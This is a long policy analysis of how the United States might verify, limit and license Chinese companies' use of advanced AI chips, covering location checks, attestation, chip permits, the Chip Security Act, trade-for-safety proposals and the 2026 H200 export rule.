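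The lab might instead leave the new model where it is and serve it to users as an upgrade. But the device also records what comes in over the cables, so if the lab registers a new model that never arrived that way, the verifier has good reason to ask where it was made.

This test would give BIS fairly strong evidence about the chatbot cluster, provided the site was properly monitored. A lab that both trained and ran models there would be much harder to check, because the verifier could no longer treat signs of training as a breach and would have to judge each training job.

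### What exists now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table shows those most relevant to a rented cluster.

| Method | What a verifier could learn | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records and power meters | Roughly how much computing took place | Usable now |
| Inspection of the site | Whether the chips are there | Usable now |
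| Attestation with commercial chips | Which chips and which software | Near term |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near term, using software |
| Attestation of whole jobs | Which model and data a job used | Needs research |
| Operation counters that resist tampering | How much computing each chip did | Needs research and new chips |
| Records that prove how a model was trained | Whether training went as declared | Needs research |
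| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Every party's consent | Speculative |

The methods that work today mostly measure quantities from outside the chip. Methods that would identify what the chip computed are still being researched, and several require changes to the chip.

The H100, for example, already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so a determined owner might be able to falsify the readings. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Even at that size, they would use only about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Time is a bigger obstacle. Researchers cited in the taxonomy expect leading chip companies to need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and another four years for the new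 chips to become widespread. If work started now, the chips would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. By then Chinese companies may have enough chips of their own to turn down American chips that count operations.

Baker and colleagues make a similar case for putting the checking equipment outside the chip. Sensors and network devices can be added to existing data centers, and engineers can design them for security alone. But a device that taps the links between servers can receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a 1,000-gigabyte drive in ten seconds. It would therefore have to keep only small random samples, and nobody yet knows how to reliably reconstruct a whole job from them.

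### Locating a chip by signal delay

Attestation is more useful for export control when the verifier also times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass fiber in a millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and gets the signed answer back one millisecond later, the round trip was at most about 200 kilometers, so the chip is within about 100 kilometers of the server.

Cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign, so most chips are closer than the delay suggests. A chip's owner can add delay, but can make the signal arrive sooner only by sending it by radio, which is about 50% faster than fiber. A radio link would extend the 100 kilometers to 150.

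For many purposes, knowing a chip's rough location is enough. A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometers away over fiber, or 1,500 by radio. It cannot be in China, because Hainan, one of the nearest parts of China, is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years, which is very little compared with the value of the chips that smugglers have diverted. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

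A missing response is harder to interpret. The chip may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off, or in a laboratory that keeps its machines offline for security. The verifier would need to follow up with an inspection.

A location check also reveals nothing about remote users. It would correctly show that every chip Tencent rents in Japan is in Japan. The check would have helped investigate the suspicion in the Megaspeed case that chips had left Southeast Asia for China, but it would not have shown who was logging in to the chips that stayed.

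In December 2025, Nvidia announced software for this purpose called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (December 1, 2026) reported that Nvidia would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. These companies are among the hosts most likely to have Chinese tenants. The tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. But Nvidia sets and enforces this requirement itself, and it earns money from the hosts it checks.

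### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under that version's central provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable".

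The definition is broad enough to include both software that answers timed challenges and periodic audits at the buyer's site, and Commerce would choose among the qualifying methods. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. A host that knows when the auditors are coming can make sure the right number of chips are in the building. The provision also appears to apply to chips only when they next change hands or uses, so a host could keep running its existing machines without the mechanism.

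The industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill and so has an interest in its success, says Nvidia staff told him the opposite in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia has just made location verification compulsory for some of its customers, which makes it hard to argue that the company cannot verify where its chips are.

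The act could soon become law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not published the final text by December 4, so the wording on chip security may still change. If the defense bill passes in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the requirement would take effect by December 2027.

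### When someone can open the machine

All of these signatures depend on the private key staying secret and the start-up checks continuing to work. Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated some of the protections in current use. Baker and colleagues describe the record as "mixed at best", with several cases of individuals on small budgets bypassing leading companies' security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Nvidia's protections rely partly on processors with this technology to check the reports from its AI chips.

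Manufacturers designed confidential computing to protect a cloud customer from other customers and from software attacks by a dishonest operator. They generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as outside its scope. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the silicon lasts as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

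The chips' location therefore matters a great deal. In a rented cluster, the Chinese lab never touches the machines, so the verifier mainly has to worry about the host colluding with its tenant, and guards, cameras and surprise visits can deal with much of that risk. If the chips were in Shanghai, the verifier would depend on attestation most, but attestation would also be weakest there, because the holder could take the chips apart at leisure with help from a state's laboratories.

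Physical attacks are still expensive to repeat. If the verifier keeps a list of all 1,000 chips, someone who extracts one chip's key can forge reports only from that chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as implausible that even a state would open thousands of chips one by one, and argues for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, which inspectors could look for in a random sample. It treats a flaw planted during design or manufacture as a greater concern, because every chip in the production run would have it.

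### Who makes the chips and holds the keys

Nvidia currently fills most of the roles in attestation for advanced AI chips. It designs the chip, approves its firmware, vouches for its keys and publishes the values that a verifier should expect. The US government can compel Nvidia to cooperate but still has to rely on the company's engineering. A Chinese lab has to trust that the approved firmware does only what Nvidia says, while Beijing openly suspects American chips of containing hidden functions.

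Baker and colleagues note that a manufacturer may be able to transfer the power to approve firmware to an outside verifier by revoking its own key. Nvidia could then no longer change the firmware on its own, but both sides would have to trust the verifier. The transfer would also not protect against a circuit hidden in the silicon.

Inspectors could look for such circuits by removing the layers of a random sample of chips one at a time and comparing each layer with the design. This would destroy the sample and require Nvidia to disclose its most valuable drawings. A 2026 survey from Oxford, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The Chinese side could propose Huawei's chips instead, since Huawei has its own form of confidential computing, but the United States would then be relying on Huawei's keys.

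The fingerprinting device avoids part of the problem because each side brings its own processors and watches the other's through the glass splitters. Both sides would still have to accept the guards at the site and the facility that reruns the samples.

The United States could impose its own terms on the 1,000 chips in Malaysia. Nvidia would hold the keys, BIS or someone it appointed would do the verification, and a lab that objected could decline to rent. These terms would be harder to impose on chips in Shanghai. China would physically hold machines whose keys and firmware it did not control, while the United States would depend on signatures from machines it could not freely inspect. Each side would want someone it trusted to hold the keys, but there is currently no institution that both trust to do so.

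## Could access be licensed in return for safety commitments?

Access to rented chips could be licensed this way, provided a host or an inspector can check that the lab keeps its commitments. BIS could let a host in Malaysia supply a Chinese lab on condition that the lab tests each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If the lab refused, the host could close the account. Licensing chips located in China is harder because the lab would still have them after breaking its commitments, so a mechanism inside the chip would have to enforce the license.

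### A chip that needs a renewed permit

One way to build a license into a chip is to make the chip run at full speed only while it has a valid permit, and slow down or stop when the permit runs out. Gabriel Kulp and other RAND researchers set out this idea, called offline licensing, in a 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) calls the permit an "operating license" and compares it to the product keys that unlock paid software.

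To renew its permit, the chip generates a random number, which the lab sends to the licensor along with the chip's identity. The licensor signs a message containing the number, the identity and a new allowance of computing. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into its circuits, then counts down the allowance as it works. As in attestation, the fresh number stops the lab from reusing an old message, and the identity stops it from using one chip's permit on another. The lab could bring permits in on a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.

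The allowance should be an amount of operations or running time, not a calendar date, because a chip without an outside connection can count its own work but has no trustworthy way to track the date. Switching the chip off would pause the count, but it would also stop the chip from doing anything useful.

The many small security circuits proposed for counting operations could also enforce permits. Each would check the permit separately and block part of the chip if the check failed, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the weakness of this design is that the circuits are spread across the chip, with no single casing to protect them.

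Permits also create a new target for theft, the licensor's signing key. Anyone who stole it could issue permits for every chip that accepts permits signed with it. If a fault stopped the licensor from sending renewals, thousands of law-abiding customers could lose service, which is a reason to slow chips down at first when a permit expires and stop them only later.

### How much computing remains after a breach

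A state that breaks the deal gets no new permits but can still use those it has. It would do best to break the deal just after a renewal, so the seller should assume the state will have a full permit left to use.

A thousand H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed do about 4 × 10^17 operations a second (1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4). Over 30 days (2.6 million seconds), they do about 1 × 10^24 operations, or about 2 × 10^24 with 8-bit numbers. The table compares different permit lengths with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek needed to train V3.

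| Permit for 1,000 H100s | Operations, 16-bit | Operations, 8-bit | Share of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 6% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 26% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 77% |
| One year | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Three complete runs |

A 30-day permit is therefore a fairly tight limit for a cluster of this size, but it would be far too loose for one like the cluster of 15,000 Blackwell chips that Tencent reportedly rents in Japan. That cluster could do 3.5 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 30 days, more than ten times the number used to train V3. To limit each permit to 10^24 operations, the licensor would have to renew it about every 21 hours. Setting permits in operations makes more sense than giving every customer the same number of days.

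The calculation bounds only the computing done after the breach. A lab could behave well for three months, save a nearly finished model and use its last permit to complete it. It could also use the time to run a model it already had. At 2,000 word fragments a second per chip, 1,000 H100s would generate about 5 trillion fragments in 30 days, which could support many cyberattacks.

The limit also depends on the chip withstanding tampering by an owner who no longer cares about getting caught. CNAS distinguishes between owners who might cheat in secret and owners who are openly hostile. Hardware that shows signs of tampering may be enough against the first kind, but a state that has abandoned the deal can expel the inspectors who would look for those signs. A permit for chips in China would therefore need to require chips that cannot be opened without destroying them.

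None of this hardware is necessary for rented chips, because the host can apply the same limits through its own systems. It can grant the lab's account a fixed number of chip-hours and add more only after BIS approves. The lab would have to corrupt the host to get around these limits.

### Limits on connections and a processor that applies rules

The RAND report's other main idea was the "fixed set," in which each chip would exchange data at high speed only with partners chosen in advance. A buyer could order many small groups of chips but could not join them into one large training cluster.

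A rack of 72 Blackwell chips that can link only to each other would suit a chatbot company, because it has enough memory to run several copies of a trillion-weight model. But it would be slow at training large models. At 40% of its 16-bit speed, it would need about 19 months to do the arithmetic that went into training DeepSeek-V3.

A fixed set of chips needs no license renewals, so no one can shut the chips down later by refusing one. That makes it easier for the buyer to accept but gives the seller no power to punish a breach. The chips still need an ordinary, slower connection to the outside world, which is a technical weakness because methods such as DiLoCo could use that connection to train one model across many sets.

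A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check its work against rules agreed by the parties. The processor would sit inside a tamper-proof casing and monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. It could count operations, require a permit, or block a large training job unless an approved tester had signed it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presented the design as a tool for international agreements, and the group published fuller versions in 2025.

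The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that no one be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even with sophisticated physical tampering. It also requires that decision-makers be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. The second requirement would be very useful in a long agreement, since a compute limit written in 2026 may make little sense in 2029. But whoever can update the rules can also make them stricter, which would worry the buyer, so it would want updates to require its own signature.

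The single casing is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but anyone who gets past it defeats all the protections. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

### What engineers have built

Engineers have built far less than researchers have proposed. Chip companies already sell some hardware with features that a license key unlocks, but they designed these locks for commercial reasons, not to stop a government from bypassing them. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and the security startup Mithril Security showed that the security module in an Intel processor could block unauthorized use of an AI model, according to a Wired article excerpted by CNAS (2024). The demonstration controlled only one model on an ordinary processor, not everything an AI chip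 might run.

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that securing such features would take 18 months to four years. The shorter period has passed, but the estimate assumed that companies would start work, and they have had little reason to do so.

CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers better access to export markets if they built in agreed security features. The department could, for example, ease the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with a defined set of features from new export restrictions. Nvidia could then justify the engineering cost by pointing to a market it would otherwise lose. Until someone builds these chips, usage licenses can be enforced reliably only if the host keeps the machines.

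### Proposals that trade access for commitments

The most developed proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI models for catastrophic risks, share the benefits of AI, and keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights away from nonmembers. The benefits could include subsidized use of models or computing capacity reserved for running them.

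An international body would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect, members would review one another, and powerful states would also use their intelligence services. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced AI hardware and software. O'Keefe doesn't say who would vote on expulsion, but does suggest procedures to restrain the most powerful members.

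O'Keefe also noted that a badly designed bargain could let a state "walk away with shared assets" after breaking its promises. That is a reason to offer rented computing, which the host can stop supplying, before offering chips. Governments that build advanced AI themselves are another problem for the plan, because they would be regulating their own projects and would be least willing to report their military work.

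The essay leaves open whether China would be a member. O'Keefe expected the plan to be much weaker without China if Chinese companies succeeded in making their own advanced chips. They now make too few to supply many other countries, but China can offer other kinds of help. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. To attract those countries, a club that demands regulation has to offer them something better than China does.

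Belfield (2025) proposes a more explicit trade in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would certify each state's regulation of advanced AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without a certificate from importing advanced chips. The plan also includes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models. If only that project could train such models, China would be accepting inspections in return for chips it could not use for its main ambition.

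The table compares these plans with the CNAS proposal and with a license that BIS could write today for a single rental.

| Proposal | What is promised | What is checked | Who decides on a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Regulation of advanced AI, shared benefits, no supply to nonmembers | National laws and how states apply them | Not settled | Expulsion and loss of hardware and software |
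| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | A certified system of regulation | The system, by an international agency | The agency, by withholding the certificate | No imports of advanced chips |
| CNAS's operating licenses | Security features from the chipmaker, lawful use from the owner | The features, the chip's ownership and claims about its use | The manufacturer or a regulator | The chip gets no new permit |
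| A BIS license for one rental | Testing before release, a cap on compute | Test results and chip-hours | BIS | The host stops the service |

Some proposals name China as a main party but don't offer it chip access in return for safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues, by analogy with the Cold War, that rivals can compete commercially and still sign agreements that benefit both. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about what 1,000 H100s do in a month. Both countries would give up larger training runs, so access to American chips would not be much of an inducement.

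Baker and colleagues come closer to proposing a trade. They argue that if governments could verify how exported chips are used, they could replace bans on whole countries with narrower limits, and American companies could earn more. But verification would not settle who has the right to declare a breach. A treaty could avoid some of that argument by treating refusal to cooperate as a breach, as nuclear inspectors in effect do. The licensor would then need to show only that the lab had not handed over its records, which is much easier than proving it had trained a forbidden model.

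### Which promises can be checked

A cap on compute is the easiest promise to check when it covers a single rented cluster, because the host counts the chip-hours and can stop supplying more. The lab could exceed the cap there only with the host's help. A cap on all the compute a company or country uses is much harder to check, because inspectors would have to know about every data center, including those filled with Huawei's chips.

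To verify evaluations before release, the checker has to know that the agreed tests were run on the model the lab later released. The lab could register a hash of the weights, and the tests could run under confidential computing. If the lab then published the weights, anyone could download them and compare their hash with the registered one. If it offered the model only as an online service, the checker could rerun a sample of its answers.

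Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and withdrawing access after a dangerous model is published would not undo the release. If the model were trained on a rented cluster, the host could enforce the testing condition earlier by withholding the finished weights until the model passed. This would not cover models the lab trained at home or changes it made after downloading the weights.

Passing a test also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues warn that even if a state can verify that a model scored below a limit, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. American and Chinese officials might agree fairly easily on a test for help with biological weapons, but agreeing on a test for skill in cyberattacks would be harder because both governments want that skill.

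Inspectors can only partly verify a lab's promise to keep its model weights secure. They can check who has access to the weights, how the lab encrypts them and whether it logs copies, but a theft may leave no trace. A promise not to publish certain weights is easier to verify because a breach would be public immediately. A Chinese lab also cannot credibly promise to keep its weights from its own government, and that may be the promise Washington wants.

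A promise of no military use is the hardest to check. The lab could train a model for customer service and give a copy to a military institute, which could run it on Chinese chips. Activity on the rented cluster would look the same. Evidence would have to come from procurement records, spies or employees who talked. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs almost ready to use, but note that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. BIS could still reasonably ban military use in a license, so that it could revoke the license if evidence appeared, but it should not grant access because of that promise.

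### Is the price worth paying?

Whether a buyer would agree depends on which commitment Washington asks for. Testing a model before release costs little compared with training it, and Chinese regulations already require security assessments of many public AI services, though these deal largely with political content. A company that wanted to rent 5,000 chips would probably accept an additional test for dangerous abilities if it could keep its code and weights confidential.

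A national cap on training would be a far larger concession. It could lock China into second place, and no Chinese government would accept that in return for a few rented clusters. The largest plausible offer would restore all the computing power that Chinese companies rent from the cloud, which on King's lower estimate would add about a third to China's domestic supply. That might secure testing, security inspections and limits on what companies do with the rented chips, but probably not a limit on what they do with their own.

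Recent evidence suggests that demand for the chips Washington already offers is weak. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American policy, and the H200 is older than the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies were renting, so his remark is little guide to what they would pay for better ones. But it suggests that Washington cannot assume there will be buyers for every chip it permits, let alone buyers willing to accept inspections.

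The buyer also has to believe that keeping its promises will preserve its access. If it thinks there is a 2% chance each month that Washington will end access whatever it does, it can expect about 50 more months (1 ÷ 0.02); at 10%, it can expect only ten. If breaking the promise would bring a gain worth 20 months of access, and the licensor would certainly notice, the buyer would keep the promise in the first case and break it in the second. An unreliable seller therefore gets less compliance, even with excellent inspectors.

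The United States has reversed its policies on the H20, the AI Diffusion Rule and cloud rentals, so its record does not inspire much confidence. There may have been good reasons for each decision, but a Chinese company planning a five-year project would see a high risk of another reversal in any given month.

Longer permits would reassure the buyer, but they would also let it do more after a breach. With 1,000 H100s, moving from a 30-day permit to a one-year permit raises the computing it could still use from about a quarter of a DeepSeek-V3 training run to about three runs. A better compromise is a long license with short permits. BIS would commit to two years of supply and list the acts that count as a breach, and the host would release chip-hours every month. The buyer would know what it had to do to keep its access, and the seller would have little computing at risk at any time.

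The parties would also have to agree on who can stop the chips. Requiring both American and Chinese signatures for every renewal would let either government stop them, while requiring both signatures to stop them would leave neither able to punish the other. Adding the host state and requiring any two of three signatures would avoid a deadlock, but Malaysia would then have the deciding vote in a dispute between its two largest trading partners, which it might not want. Baker and colleagues also favor requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, to guard against abuse. For rented chips, governments could put such a rule in a contract with the host without waiting for new hardware. The United States would have to give up some of its freedom to change its policy, which it has so far shown no wish to do.

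### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits," as quoted in The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the same two steps. It also covers subjects such as tariffs and narcotics, but not chips or access to computing power.

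The incident channel could become useful, but its terms are vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

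The White House also tried to limit expectations. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," The Next Web reported. An inspectorate of the kind O'Keefe or Belfield has in mind would almost certainly be a step toward global governance, but a condition in an American export license would not, because Washington alone would write and enforce it.

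On November 10, Bessent described a slightly more practical agenda. The two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest item on the public agenda to a commitment that a license could use. Exchanging methods doesn't oblige either country to apply them, but a test that both had helped design would be easier to put in a license than one the United States wrote alone.

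Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has described how compliance would be checked. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

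The claim that the leaders agreed to establish basic safety guardrails has weaker support. It appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but not in Bessent's account or Xinhua's. The same article says the two sides agreed to maintain the trade truce, whereas AsiaOne reported that the truce's fate would probably depend on a December meeting. Trump also spoke against global rules for AI in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*.

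None of these accounts describes an offer of computing power in return for safety commitments. The United States instead tightened access that week. The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the remote-access rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Bessent treated safety talks and chip controls as separate, saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that remote access "has been curtailed."

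BIS could try a small version of this trade without waiting for Trump and Xi's next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. It could license one Chinese company to rent a few thousand chips, require a safety test before the model's weights leave the data center, and release the chip-hours a month at a time. Beijing would not have to sign anything, because the company would make the commitment, but it could still forbid the company to accept.

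## What happened when access came with conditions?

Beijing has kept its companies from taking chips that Washington was willing to license. In January 2026, BIS created a way for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. By November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland in bulk. No one is known to have checked how buyers used the chips that reached the mainland. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted heavier conditions, and Washington offered it better chips, most of them for data centers that American companies would run.

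### The terms for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 that exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with their memory. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far too powerful to qualify.

The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS therefore made it easier for Alibaba to put the chips in Shanghai than in Malaysia, where American officials might have some influence.

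BIS caps a product's shipments to China at 50% of its shipments to American customers for domestic use, measured in total TPP. The count starts with the product's first commercial shipment, so American sales from before the rule raise the allowance. If American customers had bought a million H200s by the time Nvidia applied, it could send 500,000 to China. BIS can check compliance with the cap from shipping records, without entering China. But each product has its own allowance, so the cap doesn't limit the total computing power China receives.

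An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory chooses the sample and cannot have a financial stake in the deal. It measures the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds to confirm that they do not exceed the license's limits. This test is the strictest check in the rule, but it takes place before the buyer starts using the chips.

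The remaining conditions concern users. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no military user will get remote access. It must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and physical security. It must also list any intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is based there. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean naming every domestic customer who will use the chips. A cloud company's customers change all the time, but the rule sets no schedule for updating the list.

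A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to share model weights trained on them with anyone the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. A Chinese cloud company that trained a model on its H200s and published the weights would appear to break this promise, though an outsider could not easily tell which chips it had used.

### The 25% payment

The US government also collects 25% on these sales through a separate tariff. Nvidia's supplier TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the government charges the tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This route also allows the American laboratory to test them.

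Raising the money indirectly, through a tariff on imports, has a legal advantage. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a license application. An import tariff raises much the same money and is formally neither, though a court might look at its substance rather than its form.

The payment does not buy any additional checking, and the government that decides whether a sale is safe earns money when it approves one. The payment would come to about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, if customs valued the chips at their sale price.

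### How many chips got through

Washington approved the sale of far more chips to China than Beijing let in. Reuters reported in May that ten Chinese companies had clearance, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By November, about two dozen could buy or handle H200s, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. These figures count companies, some of which may hold more than one license.

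The number of chips approved is less clear. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian account of a Bloomberg report, puts it at 272,000 by May and the total for Nvidia and AMD at several hundred thousand. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 H200s.

Deliveries started late. On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 H200 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, several large internet companies had received about that many, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

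Even a cluster of 10,000 H200s has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 158 million, 13 times the amount a foreign host can now rent to Chinese companies without a license. In 90 days it provides 21.6 million chip-hours, nearly eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which comes from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at a low price of $20,000 a chip, sales of $2.4 billion would cover only 120,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sold, or perhaps the estimate is too high. The evidence that few chips reached the mainland is stronger, because Kessler's testimony and the reported deliveries both support it.

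### What Beijing told its companies

In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to The Information, as cited by AsiaOne. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

A month later, regulators were telling companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, to leave room for Chinese chipmakers. The companies could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

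The Chinese and American governments' conditions left almost nowhere to use the chips. Beijing wanted them outside the mainland, while BIS would normally refuse a license for anywhere except China and Macau. Hong Kong satisfied both because American export law treats it as part of China, so the chips accumulated there.

Chinese companies evidently wanted Nvidia's hardware, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had remarked on "a paucity of orders." By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price. But the Chinese government held back the most useful chips these companies could legally buy because it was concerned about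 depending on the United States.

The American side then stopped the arrangement, without BIS having to revoke any licenses. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive days earlier.

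### Who checked the buyers?

BIS's screening looks weak even before chips are delivered. The New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had cleared to build servers with H200s, and found an empty shell in a Beijing industrial park. The park's managers had no record of the company. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. The newspaper had earlier found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

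These are journalists' findings, and no American agency has said that either company broke the law. Still, visiting the registered address and searching the owners' names are among the simplest steps in any customer check. BIS replied that it reviews every application for national security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026.

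Pressure from a top official may be part of the explanation. Kessler reportedly pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections. This account comes from a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources and relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. If the report is right, case-by-case review was less independent in practice than it looks on paper.

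The rule allows BIS to use "any methods it deems appropriate" to confirm the exporter's statements after delivery. It does not require inspections, regular reports on use or attestation from the chips. BIS officials can ask to visit a site in China, but they need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry. No visit to an H200 site has been publicly reported.

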